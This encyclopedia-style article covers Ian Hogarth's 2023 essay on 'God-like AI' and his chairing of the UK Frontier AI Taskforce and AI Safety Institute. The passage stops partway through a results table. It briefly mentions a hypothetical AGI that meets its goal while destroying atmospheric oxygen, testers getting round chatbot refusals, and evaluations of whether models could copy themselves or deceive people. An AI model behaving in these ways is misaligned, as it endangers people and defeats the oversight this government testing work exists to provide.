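# Ian Hogarth as chair of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute, 2023–2025

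## Ian Hogarth's 2023 essay and his appointment

Ian Hogarth is a British technology investor who became chair of a new UK government taskforce on advanced AI in June 2023. Two months earlier, he had published an essay urging the leading AI companies to slow down. He studied engineering at Cambridge, where he built a program in 2005 that labelled images of breast-cancer biopsies, and later co-founded Songkick, an app for finding concerts. From 2014 he invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, and in 2021 he launched a venture capital fund, Plural. He and another investor, Nathan Benaich, began writing the annual *State of AI* report in 2018. In *AI angel-investor Ian Hogarth*, Thornhill (2019) ranked him among the world's biggest angel investors in AI (people who put their own money into young companies).

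The organisation he chaired has had four names:

- Foundation Model Taskforce, from its funding on 24 April 2023. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks.
- Frontier AI Taskforce, from 7 September 2023. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.
- AI Safety Institute (AISI), from November 2023.
- AI Security Institute (still AISI), from February 2025.

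Hogarth was still chair when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, Fortune (2025) reported. The "AI Taskforce" mentioned with the institute in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) is a separate, later body.

### The case for slowing down

Hogarth's essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, appeared in the Financial Times in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's public release. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do any intellectual task that people can do. Hogarth found the acronym too bland and wrote instead of "God-like AI", a superintelligent system that learns by itself and could be beyond human control or understanding. The essay moves rather quickly from one concept to the other, although a machine might match people at every task without being superintelligent.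 Hogarth did concede that much of the disagreement over regulation depended on whether AGI would be God-like or merely "human level".

His argument starts from the possibility that AGI is close. At a London dinner that February, he asked a prominent researcher how far off it was, and the researcher said it was possible "from now onwards". Hogarth noted that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more. His own evidence was that the computing power used to train the largest model had risen by a factor of 100 million in ten years, and that abilities had risen with it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth on the bar exam, and its successor, GPT-4, scored in the top tenth. He expected the models of 2024 to use up to 100 times the computing power of the largest in early 2023. His argument required only that nobody could rule out AGI arriving soon. He gave no date for it,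 and these trends do not establish one.

Hogarth then argued that nobody knows how to make such a system safe. Programmers can explain why ordinary software produces a given output, but they can't do this for large models. "We grow them", he wrote, and new abilities appear in jumps. He considered alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, unsolved and badly understaffed. The 2021 *State of AI* report had found fewer than 100 people working on it across the main AGI laboratories, including about 2% of the staff at DeepMind and 7% at OpenAI. He thought their results were mostly cosmetic, because companies trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests but determined testers kept getting round the refusals.

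To show how a well-meant instruction could go wrong, Hogarth borrowed a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in a passage that Longreads highlighted. The UN asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic, specifying that any by-products must be non-toxic and must not harm fish. The AGI devises a catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The story is hypothetical and assumes a machine powerful enough to act on that scale. Hogarth's comparison with the first nuclear test, in 1945, is harder to dismiss. Physicists knew enough to show beforehand that the bomb was almost certain not to ignite the atmosphere, but nobody could make a similar calculation for a large language model.

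DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 and bought by Google four years later, had started the race to build AGI, and OpenAI had joined in 2015. By Hogarth's figures, DeepMind raised $23 million in 2012, when it was the only AGI start-up; in 2023 at least eight organisations had raised $20 billion between them. Many of the people in charge admitted to him privately that they had no way yet to slow down together. Al-Sibai, in *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, quoted his anger that "a small group of private companies" could take decisions affecting every life on Earth "without democratic oversight". Hogarth doubted that China would win if American and British firms held back. He thought the Communist Party unlikely to let a company build anything more powerful than Xi Jinping, and he expected US sanctions on advanced chips to keep Chinese laboratories behind. Much of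 the case for slowing down rested on these two forecasts.

Hogarth therefore argued that governments should step in. He asked legislators to question the heads of the laboratories under oath about their timelines, to invite independent experts to cross-examine them, and to demand a full record of the security problems found in testing. He wanted governments to control access to the most advanced hardware, and thought they had only until the end of 2023 to do so. He also urged the companies to coordinate more closely or even merge.

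For the longer term, he proposed two sets of rules. Narrowly useful AI would go through something like the trials for new drugs. Work on God-like AI would face much stricter rules, like those for "gain-of-function" research on viruses, which governments have at times halted. In a thought experiment he called "The Island", experts would build such systems only inside a sealed facility with no outside network connection. Any attempt elsewhere would be a crime, and nothing could leave the island for commercial use until it was provably safe. He cited Cern, the intergovernmental particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a precedent for removing the profit motive from the work.

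The essay does not address a difficulty with its island proposal. If nobody can yet demonstrate what a large model will do, nobody can prove that one is safe, so no model could leave the island until the science changes. Someone would also have to judge the proof, and the people best able to do that worked for the AI companies.

Hogarth expected the AI race to continue until a catastrophe alerted the public and governments to the danger. In *God-Like AI Is Closer Than You Think. Aaron Meets Ian Hogarth*, a May 2023 interview with Novara Media, he worried about the automation of perhaps millions of jobs and about a machine that can raise its own intelligence. He thought political elites had so far ignored the prospect of such a machine.

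### What the critics said

Some of the objections predated the essay. In March 2023 more than 1,800 people, including Hogarth, had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the dangers of language models. In response, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by co-author Timnit Gebru's research institute, DAIR, called the harms of AI "real and present" and blamed the people and corporations deploying it. The statement called for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Another co-author, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". She also found it unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4. Hogarth's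 island proposal has a similar problem, since a ban on attempts to build God-like AI needs some test for telling such an attempt from an ambitious ordinary model, and he offered none.

Others disputed that the danger was near or real. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work underlying modern AI, mocked the letter and called people with these fears "doomers". In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against "sci-fi" "dressed up as science" and called for attention to current problems.

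An editorial in Nature that June went further and argued that talk of doomsday is itself harmful. It said that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also said that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The criticism about regulation fits Hogarth poorly, because he had asked for sworn testimony, hardware controls and a ban on selling the most advanced systems. But he fits rather well into the narrow group the editorial described, since he was a wealthy investor who knew many of the laboratories' leaders personally, and that same month the government put him in charge of its work on the subject.

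Hogarth had tried to answer the charge of distraction in advance. He wrote that present and future harms overlap, and that an industry spending billions of dollars could afford to work on both at once. He quoted with approval Gebru's advice to build "well-scoped, well-defined systems" instead of a god. His argument is convincing about money, but ministers' attention is scarcer. Looking back on 2023, the AI Now Institute argued that fears for the future had often overshadowed material harms and drawn policymakers away from enforcing existing laws. Price and Connelly (2023) disagreed in *Nature and the Machines*, arguing that the danger lay in critics such as the journal *Nature* pushing the question of extinction aside or into the distant future.

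A Financial Times column, reposted by Today in the Markets, reported a suggestion that the two camps were mostly arguing about different things. People worried about safety tend to see the problem as lying in the technology and look for a technical fix, while people worried about ethics see it as lying in society and the economy. The columnist advised regulators to enforce existing law on human rights, privacy, data and competition straight away, and said that more radical ideas, such as Hogarth's Cern, deserved a longer-term debate. The two agendas are evidently compatible as policy.

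### The job

The government set up the Taskforce before it had found a chair. It committed the first £100 million on 24 April 2023, and its announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, was mainly about growth. The money would build the UK's own "sovereign" capability and spread the use of foundation models across the economy. It would fund infrastructure and purchases for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The announcement also covered safety, which the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the greatest capability the country could develop. Matt Clifford, chair of the research funder ARIA, advised ministers while they looked for someone to lead the Taskforce.

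Eight weeks later, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* shifted the emphasis to safety research, which was to be the priority in the months before the first global summit on AI safety, hosted by the UK that autumn. Neither announcement indicates that Hogarth caused the change. The government also kept its original aims, and in September ministers still expected the Taskforce to deliver uses of AI in the public sector.

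The announcement came out on 18 June 2023, but Hogarth already had the job. The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records his start as 12 June. (The same document elsewhere dates his appointment to 14 June.)

Hogarth reported directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and to the technology secretary, by then Chloe Smith. The taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Covid-19 vaccines for the UK, and ministers promised the same agility and delegated authority. The comparison suits the speed they wanted better than the task, because the vaccine unit knew what it was trying to buy, whereas Hogarth had just written in the Financial Times that nobody had a method for making advanced AI safe.

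The usual controls on spending still applied despite the direct line to Downing Street. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), described a team of civil servants working alongside the researchers. A senior official in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) oversaw that team and reported to the permanent secretary, the department's top civil servant, who was accountable for the spending.

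Hogarth took no salary. He told TIME, for its profile *Ian Hogarth* (2023), that £100 million was the largest sum any state had put into AI safety. It was small by the industry's standards, as OpenAI had raised $300 million in a single round that April. He accepted that the government could not compete at training frontier models, since one training run might cost $100 million, but he thought it could afford safety research. He also said the Taskforce would begin with near-term risks such as cyberattacks and the design of dangerous pathogens. This brought him closer to critics who had emphasised near-term risks, but their examples had been bias and exploitative labour.

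Hogarth's role was modest compared with the ambitions of his essay. The Taskforce would do research and inform work on international "guardrails". AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models, but the announcement gave it no power to compel them or to stop a training run. Hogarth did get a budget and a chance to build expertise within the state. On Twitter, he asked AI specialists and safety researchers anywhere in the world to contact him if they wanted to build "state capacity", meaning the staff, skills and equipment a government needs to do a task itself. The Taskforce made its first hires within weeks.

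### His investments

Hogarth was an investor in AI companies, and his new job was to examine such companies. In his essay, he had described himself as a small shareholder in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and said he could no longer invest in companies that contributed to the AI race. When he was appointed, he agreed terms with DSIT's permanent secretary, and the UK government later published them.

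He could not hold investments directly related to the Taskforce's work. Four of his holdings fell within that scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department considered it out of scope. (Faculty's chief executive had publicly welcomed the Taskforce's funding in April.)

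The sale price was the value of the shares in June 2023, when Hogarth became chair. He would get none of any later rise in Anthropic's value, so nothing he did in office could increase what he received. The published terms do not include the buyers' names, the dates of sale or the sums.

Hogarth's sales did not include his shares in Stability AI. He "made arrangements" to receive no personal financial gain from them, but the terms do not specify what the arrangements were.

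He also agreed to take no part in procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and to keep non-public information from the job away from his outside interests. He remained a general partner at Plural and chair of another company, Phasecraft. He would recuse himself from Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. The agreement applied the same restriction to any direct economic interest in such companies, except where he counted as a minority passive investor in a collective fund.

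These terms prevented the most obvious abuse, in which a chair promotes or goes easy on a laboratory and then profits from its shares. But Plural could still invest in companies within the institute's scope, so long as Hogarth stayed out of the decision. He could also keep AI holdings that the department judged to be out of scope, so the effect of the terms depended heavily on how it defined that scope. The essay had named a stake in Helsing, a European company that makes AI for defence, and Helsing is not among the four. The published terms also set no rule about taking jobs with AI companies afterwards. Clifford ran into a related problem in September 2026, when he took a full-time role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* reported that he resigned as chair within days.

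In June 2023 the government disclosed only that Hogarth would divest from companies building foundation models or tools to make them safe. According to the UK government's page for *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024), it first published his declaration of interests on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after he started, so outsiders had to wait until then to check them.

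## Recruiting AI researchers into government

As chair, Hogarth had no power over AI companies, but he could hire. He wrote four progress reports between September 2023 and May 2024, and much of each is about recruitment. He wanted to build state capacity, mainly by hiring researchers who could run experiments on frontier models themselves, so that ministers did not have to rely on what the companies told them.

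### The case for in-house experts

Hogarth argued in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) that as models improved, they could add to cyber and biological threats, which were the Taskforce's first concern. Somebody therefore had to measure what the models could do. If only the companies could do this, they would be "marking their own homework", so he wanted a neutral third party to develop the tests.

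When Hogarth arrived, only one of DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher. He quoted Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who had said that May that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth largely agreed, and took this as a reason to hire.

Hogarth also expected the workload to grow. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that GPT-4 had been the only model of its scale when OpenAI trained it, and that there would probably be ten by mid-2024 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). If so, occasional outside advice would quickly become outdated.

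The argument has a gap, because a neutral third party need not be a government department. A university or a non-profit could run the same tests, and several non-profits were soon helping the Taskforce. Jade Leung, one of Hogarth's main recruits, said in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that a body representing the public should make the big decisions about AI, and that only governments could do so legitimately. That is a good reason for ministers to have experts close at hand, but a weaker reason to do the laboratory work in Whitehall. Geoffrey Irving, another senior recruit, later conceded part of the point in *Reflections on AISI*, where he wrote that some of the institute's work was good because it happened inside government, and some because AISI was an independent research organisation full of talented people. The case for in-house staff is probably strongest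 where the work involves secret intelligence.

### Mission against pay

Hogarth called the Taskforce "a start-up inside government". He meant mainly that it would hire specialists fast and report often, as founders do to their investors. By May 2024 he was writing about "products" that the institute could "ship". Legally, however, it was an ordinary part of DSIT. Its appointments came under the department's conflict-of-interest policy and the standard business appointment rules, which cover jobs people take after leaving government. The comparison with investors also slightly overstates the Taskforce's accountability, since investors can usually demand more figures than a founder chooses to send.

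A government department can't offer shares to make up for low salaries, as start-ups can. TIME's 2023 profile of Hogarth noted that leading machine-learning researchers could earn several million dollars a year. He told the magazine that pay had not been a barrier, because a community of researchers had been waiting for a chance to do such work and many were willing to take "a real pay cut". But in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, in October 2023, he described persuading leading researchers to join the government as the hardest challenge so far. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote. The mission was to build the first team in any G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

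The experiences of those who joined partly support him. Leung took a "big pay cut" when she left OpenAI, according to TIME's profile *Jade Leung*. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself, and that very few senior technical people worked close to policy. He therefore thought he could achieve more at AISI than in a company's safety team, and all but one of the people he consulted agreed. The move was also a relief, because safety research inside a company can speed up AI as well as make it safer, and he had been uncomfortable with that.

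These accounts show that some very employable people were persuaded to join by the Taskforce's mission. They don't show how often others were not persuaded, and the progress reports don't give the number who turned the Taskforce down.

Recruiting people by appealing to a mission also affects who applies. Several early researchers came from organisations devoted to AI safety, including Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, though others had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft. Irving said he had never worked anywhere "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously". That probably helped morale, but researchers who thought fears about advanced AI were overblown had less reason to apply.

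Distance was another obstacle, because many of the people Hogarth wanted to recruit lived around San Francisco. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, announced an office there to recruit locally and work more closely with the US government. The institute's description of its organisation in late 2026 does not mention a San Francisco office.

### Counting the experts

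Hogarth's reports give the research team's size or its members' combined years of experience in frontier AI, but rarely both at once.

| Date | Combined experience | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years | 1 |
| September 2023 | 50 years | not given |
| October 2023 | 150 years | not given |
| February 2024 | 168 years | 23 |
| May 2024 | not given | over 30 |

In September, Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce had increased state capacity by an order of magnitude in 11 weeks, if capacity was measured by experience. The arithmetic is right, but the starting point was one person, the technology secretary's policy adviser. In October, Hogarth went further and said that the team's "capacity" had tripled, although the figure that had tripled was its years of experience.

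The team had added 100 years in the seven weeks to the end of October, but only 18 between November and January. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) still called this measure "our core KPI" (key performance indicator). He also announced that two prominent researchers were leaving. David Krueger, a Cambridge machine-learning academic, was returning to research and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI whose recruitment Hogarth had announced in October, would find "other ways of collaborating".

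The total does not show how much experience the team lost when Krueger and Chowdhury left. A team of about 20 people gains roughly five years of experience in three months, so if nobody had left, newcomers would have brought only 13 of the 18 extra years. If Krueger and Chowdhury had accounted for ten years each, newcomers would have brought 33. Hogarth published no individual figures, so the real number could be inside or outside that range. It is also unclear whether the total included Irving, who had agreed to join in December but did not start until April.

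In an undated parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, a minister said that the Taskforce had 14 researchers. The answer uses the name "Frontier AI Taskforce", which places it in autumn 2023. If it dates from about the time of the October report, the team grew by nearly two-thirds by February while its experience grew by 12%. The new arrivals may have been much more junior, or the people who left may have been fairly senior. Hogarth said that he had used the period after the Bletchley summit to consolidate the team around a core research and engineering programme.

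The measure had other weaknesses. It counted ten people with three years each the same as one person with 30. It also didn't account for whether someone worked full time, even though several senior researchers were professors who kept their university posts. The reports never defined "frontier AI research", although the Taskforce also needed people who understood viruses, computer security and social harm. In the May 2024 report Hogarth dropped the measure without comment and gave only the headcount, which is cruder but easier to check.

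The House of Commons science committee praised AISI that month for its "impressive and growing" team, Research Professional News reported, and urged the next government to let it recruit the staff it needed.

In February Hogarth had set a target of 50 to 60 people by the end of 2024. The team had then grown by about two researchers a month until May. Reaching even 50 would have meant a net gain of closer to three a month for the rest of the year. It is unclear whether AISI managed this. *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung's November 2024 review, described what the institute had built but gave no headcount. The AI Security Institute had passed the target by late 2026, with more than 100 technical staff, though this may be a broader category than the "technical researchers" of the early reports.

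### The main recruits

The one researcher Hogarth found at DSIT was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who, according to Hogarth, had paused his PhD to join the department in April 2023. Rajkumar helped to make the Taskforce's first hires that summer, and also worked on the summit and the government's plans for AI computing. "We need more Nitarshans!" Hogarth wrote in September. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that Hogarth and Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, paid tribute to Rajkumar when he left the civil service in August 2024. Clifford said that few people deserved more credit for the UK's progress in building state capacity in AI. These were farewell messages from colleagues, but they agree with the other accounts of his role.

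Yarin Gal became the first research director. He led a machine-learning group at Oxford and remained an associate professor there. Krueger joined at about the same time to help plan the research programme before the summit, which makes his departure a few months later less surprising.

Leung arrived from OpenAI in October 2023. She had worked there on the governance of AGI, including regulation and safety protocols for future models. Her Oxford doctorate was on AI governance. By May 2024 she was AISI's chief technology officer, and the government later credited her with helping to build its research programme.

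Irving was the most prized recruit. In July 2023, while Hogarth and Rajkumar were recruiting, a candidate told them they might find some good people but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving had led safety teams at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. His best-known idea is an approach to alignment called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a human judge decides which has made the better case. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do.

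At AISI, Irving spent most of his early time on "safety cases", structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. He began as a research director and later became chief scientist, advising most of the institute's research teams. He also advised on policy, and in his first days he checked the technical wording of the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

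Hogarth announced Chris Summerfield's appointment alongside Irving's. Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, took charge of research on how AI affects individuals and society. He had started working with DeepMind when it was a small start-up.

The start-up also needed someone who knew how government worked. Its director, Ollie Ilott, came from the Prime Minister's private office and had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. Hogarth admired his "General Groves" energy, referring to the officer who ran the project to build the atomic bomb. Hogarth joked that he himself was still learning to speak "civil service", and in May 2024 he thanked those who had shown him "how the sausage is made". Irving thought the bureaucratic friction eased over time because people in government saw good results and gave the institute more freedom.

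### The advisory board

In September 2023 Hogarth named seven initial members of an expert advisory board. Two were AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, had shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Paul Christiano had run OpenAI's language-model alignment team before co-founding the Alignment Research Center. Three came from national security:

- Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency
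- Matt Collins, deputy national security adviser
- Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security

Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, was on the board to speak about the use of AI in everyday medicine. Clifford was vice-chair. Security officials outnumbered AI researchers on the board from the start, well over a year before the institute added "security" to its name.

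There is little public evidence of what the board did. Hogarth thanked its members in May 2024 but named no decision they influenced. Some members were clearly important in other roles. TIME reported that Clifford had helped to design the Taskforce in spring 2023, before the board existed. Bengio chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, for which AISI provided the staff. Christiano became head of AI safety at the American AI Safety Institute in April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). The British and American institutes agreed to work together that same month, though this does not show that the board was involved.

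The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had published minutes of its advisory board, of which Chowdhury was once a member. That board closed on 9 September 2023, two days after Hogarth announced his own. No comparable minutes from Hogarth's board seem to be public. The older board's interim chair, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, had questioned Hogarth's fears about AGI, The Record reported. None of the seven initial members of Hogarth's board was a comparable sceptic.

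### Partners and computing

Hogarth brought in outside organisations for some of the work. The Taskforce had 11 partner organisations by the end of October 2023, and AISI had more than 20 by February 2024. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, helped assess whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm, studied cyber risks, and Apollo Research looked for signs of deception by models. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to develop tests of social effects.

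Working with partners was a sensible way to start quickly, but it makes the government's own capacity harder to judge. The October report stated that "our research team and partners" had published hundreds of papers, but gave no separate figure for the team. If a partner designs and runs a test, the government has bought a result but has not necessarily acquired the skill to produce it. In February, Hogarth answered that AISI should be a hub for safety work done elsewhere.

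The Taskforce's partners also came from a small circle. ARC Evals had grown out of an organisation that Christiano, a Taskforce adviser, had co-founded. Faculty was another partner, so Hogarth's decision to sell his stake in it looks prudent in hindsight.

Researchers also need computing power, and Hogarth wanted his to have the same resources as their counterparts at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. They began with equipment arranged through No. 10's data science team. The Taskforce also supported plans for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with thousands of specialised chips. By late 2026 AISI had £66 million a year in funding and priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. (Other researchers use the programme too, so that sum is not AISI's own.)

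AISI still did not match the companies. In January 2025 TIME reported that it lacked the infrastructure, expertise and access needed to examine the weights of frontier models, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour. Irving told the magazine that some experiments could only be done inside the companies. He still thought so when he left AISI, but by then he thought it mattered less. He had joined expecting to give up technical safety research to advise on policy, a view he later called "a bad take". He now believed that companies' safety teams tended to pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, which left plenty for independent researchers to do.

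### Where they went

Leung, whom Hogarth had recruited, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and divided her time between Downing Street and AISI, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that she would leave both full-time roles at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

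In autumn 2025 DSIT promoted Ilott to interim director general for AI, and Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, replaced him at the institute, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* reported Ilott's appointment as head of the new AI Taskforce. Lord Vallance chairs the taskforce, which aims to put AI at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Leung advises it on security.

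Rajkumar left government to return to his PhD at Cambridge and became a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. Irving announced in 2026, about two years after he started, that he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco area for family reasons. He planned to found a non-profit for alignment research and continue advising AISI. He called the job his favourite to date and invited experienced researchers to apply for it.

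By late 2026 AISI no longer listed Irving or Gal among its leaders. Summerfield was still one of its two research directors, and the other, Pawan Mudigonda, had come from Google DeepMind. AISI could still recruit from the leading companies, which supports Hogarth's bet that its mission would attract researchers. It also means the state still relied on those companies to train some of the people who would check their work.

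## Testing AI companies' models, from Bletchley Park to the first published results

Hogarth hired researchers so that the government could test AI models itself. He gave his fullest explanation on 12 September 2023, in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. He said that private companies had driven most of the progress in frontier AI over the previous decade, and that some brilliant academics had left universities to build those companies. As a result, the developers of a new model were also the ones judging whether it was safe to release.

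His main example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released with a "system card", a document that summarised the company's safety tests and explained why it considered release appropriate. DeepMind had done something similar for AlphaFold, its protein-folding model. Hogarth called such efforts "earnest" but thought that companies judging the safety of their own models was "not a tenable situation" for a technology this powerful.

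The argument holds even if every company is honest. A company about to launch an expensive product has an incentive to stop looking for problems, and in 2023 outsiders could not verify the results it reported. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) made the same point about verification and added that only governments could test for risks to national security.

### Independence, access and power

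To check an AI company's model the way a teacher marks homework, a tester needs independence from the company, access to the model, and the power to act on the result. A tester can have one of these without the others.

The Taskforce and AISI were independent of the companies but not of ministers, who also wanted the British AI industry to grow.

A tester's access to a model can range from using the public version, like any other customer, to trying it weeks before release or studying its inner workings. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, proposes private auditors with "deep, secure access to non-public information", who would check a company's claims and practices as well as its models. This is a different answer to Hogarth's problem, since the auditors would not work for the state.

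Ministers wrote in the November 2023 paper that AISI was "not a regulator", would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. But Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, told the Lords committee that developers of the most powerful models would in future have to undergo evaluation before release.

### The companies' promise

In June 2023, several large AI companies promised the government early and deeper access to their models through the Taskforce. Hogarth wrote in the Taskforce's September report that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had "already committed" to deep access, so his researchers would not be constrained. But by the end of October, he wrote in another report that the Taskforce had been working with the companies "to secure" this access since June. Neither report specified which models the promise covered, how long before release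 researchers would get them, or how much of each model they could examine.

The timing of tests matters most for open models, which anyone can download and modify. Hogarth told the Lords that releasing an open model can be irreversible, whereas a closed system gives a government something closer to an off switch. If a tester finds a serious problem in a closed model a week after launch, the company can still restrict it, but it can't recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

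### The Bletchley summit

The government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. Hogarth's team opened the first day with ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. He had predicted that they would be "the most compelling and nuanced" presentations of frontier risks by any government to date, though by his own account no other G7 government had such a team.

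The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that powerful AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together to understand the risks. The declaration did not commit anyone to testing a particular model.

A smaller group reached a separate agreement on testing the next day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it comprised ten countries and the EU, but not China, and these companies:

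- Amazon Web Services, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft
- Anthropic, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI

(Hogarth later counted nine companies, presumably treating Google and Google DeepMind as one.)

The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. They set no deadline or penalty. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) pointed out that it was unclear which models the governments would test, or when. The British summary of the summit was firmer than the agreement, which it described as a commitment to "state-led testing".

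The agreement also gave each government a role in ensuring that outsiders tested the models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies were American, so this role fell to the US government for most of the leading models. Another clause preserved the responsibilities of governments in countries where companies deployed the models. Britain could therefore argue that it should test American models, but it had no clear right to do so.

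The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions from some participants that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course", and that governments should test models during training as well. It also records a suggestion that governments should in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its maker proved it safe, which is close to the standard in Hogarth's essay. The summit left these proposals to later meetings in South Korea and France.

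### Who was responsible for what

Rishi Sunak called the summit, and ministers and officials did the diplomacy. The Taskforce helped DSIT's summit team, and together they met representatives of more than 30 countries beforehand. Hogarth's team supplied the demonstrations and, more importantly, a group of researchers who could do some testing, without whom the British offer to test models would have been hard to take seriously.

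Rappler reported that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak also used the phrase at the summit, saying of the companies, "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework." The expression is common in Britain, so this is only weak evidence that he took the idea from Hogarth.

In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that the demonstrations and a government paper on AI risks, which included previously classified information, had "led to" two outcomes: the testing agreement, and the decision by Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, to turn the Taskforce into a lasting institute. The dates don't fit the second claim very well. Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October, as Donelan (2023) told the chair of the Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. That was six days before the demonstrations, so they could not have persuaded him, though the Taskforce's earlier work may well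 have. The decision was the ministers' to make, and Hogarth gave them credit for it.

The Taskforce became AISI on 2 November. Its research team formed the core of the new institute, and Hogarth stayed on as chair with the same advisory board. AISI took over only the safety work. The Taskforce's other main aims, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capability, stayed with policy teams in DSIT. Ministers promised to fund AISI at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money.

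The companies had promised the Taskforce access to their models, but the government wrote only that it "will seek" the same access for AISI.

### The international scientific report

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a review of the evidence on frontier AI, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a member of Hogarth's advisory board, to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the review to summarising existing research, without making policy recommendations. The review was modelled on the UN's climate panel, and thirty countries, the EU and the UN took part.

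Bengio's group published an interim report in May 2024 and the final report in January 2025. The interim report set out where scientists agreed and where they disagreed. It gave governments advice from outside the companies, but the group had to rely on published research, so the report could not replace tests of unreleased models.

### What AISI tested

In February 2024 Hogarth set out four areas for testing:

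- **Misuse:** whether a model makes it much easier to carry out a cyberattack or a chemical or biological attack
- **Societal impacts:** how people are affected by using AI, and what they use it for
- **Autonomous systems:** whether a model acting semi-independently could copy itself, deceive people or build more powerful AI
- **Safeguards:** how well a model's protections withstand attempts to get round them

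The AI Safety Institute acknowledged that it could not test every model that companies released.

AISI published its first detailed results that May, after an April test of five large language models from major laboratories. According to the AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, the public was already using all five. AISI referred to the models by colour instead of by name.

| Area | Test | Main result |
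|---|---|---|
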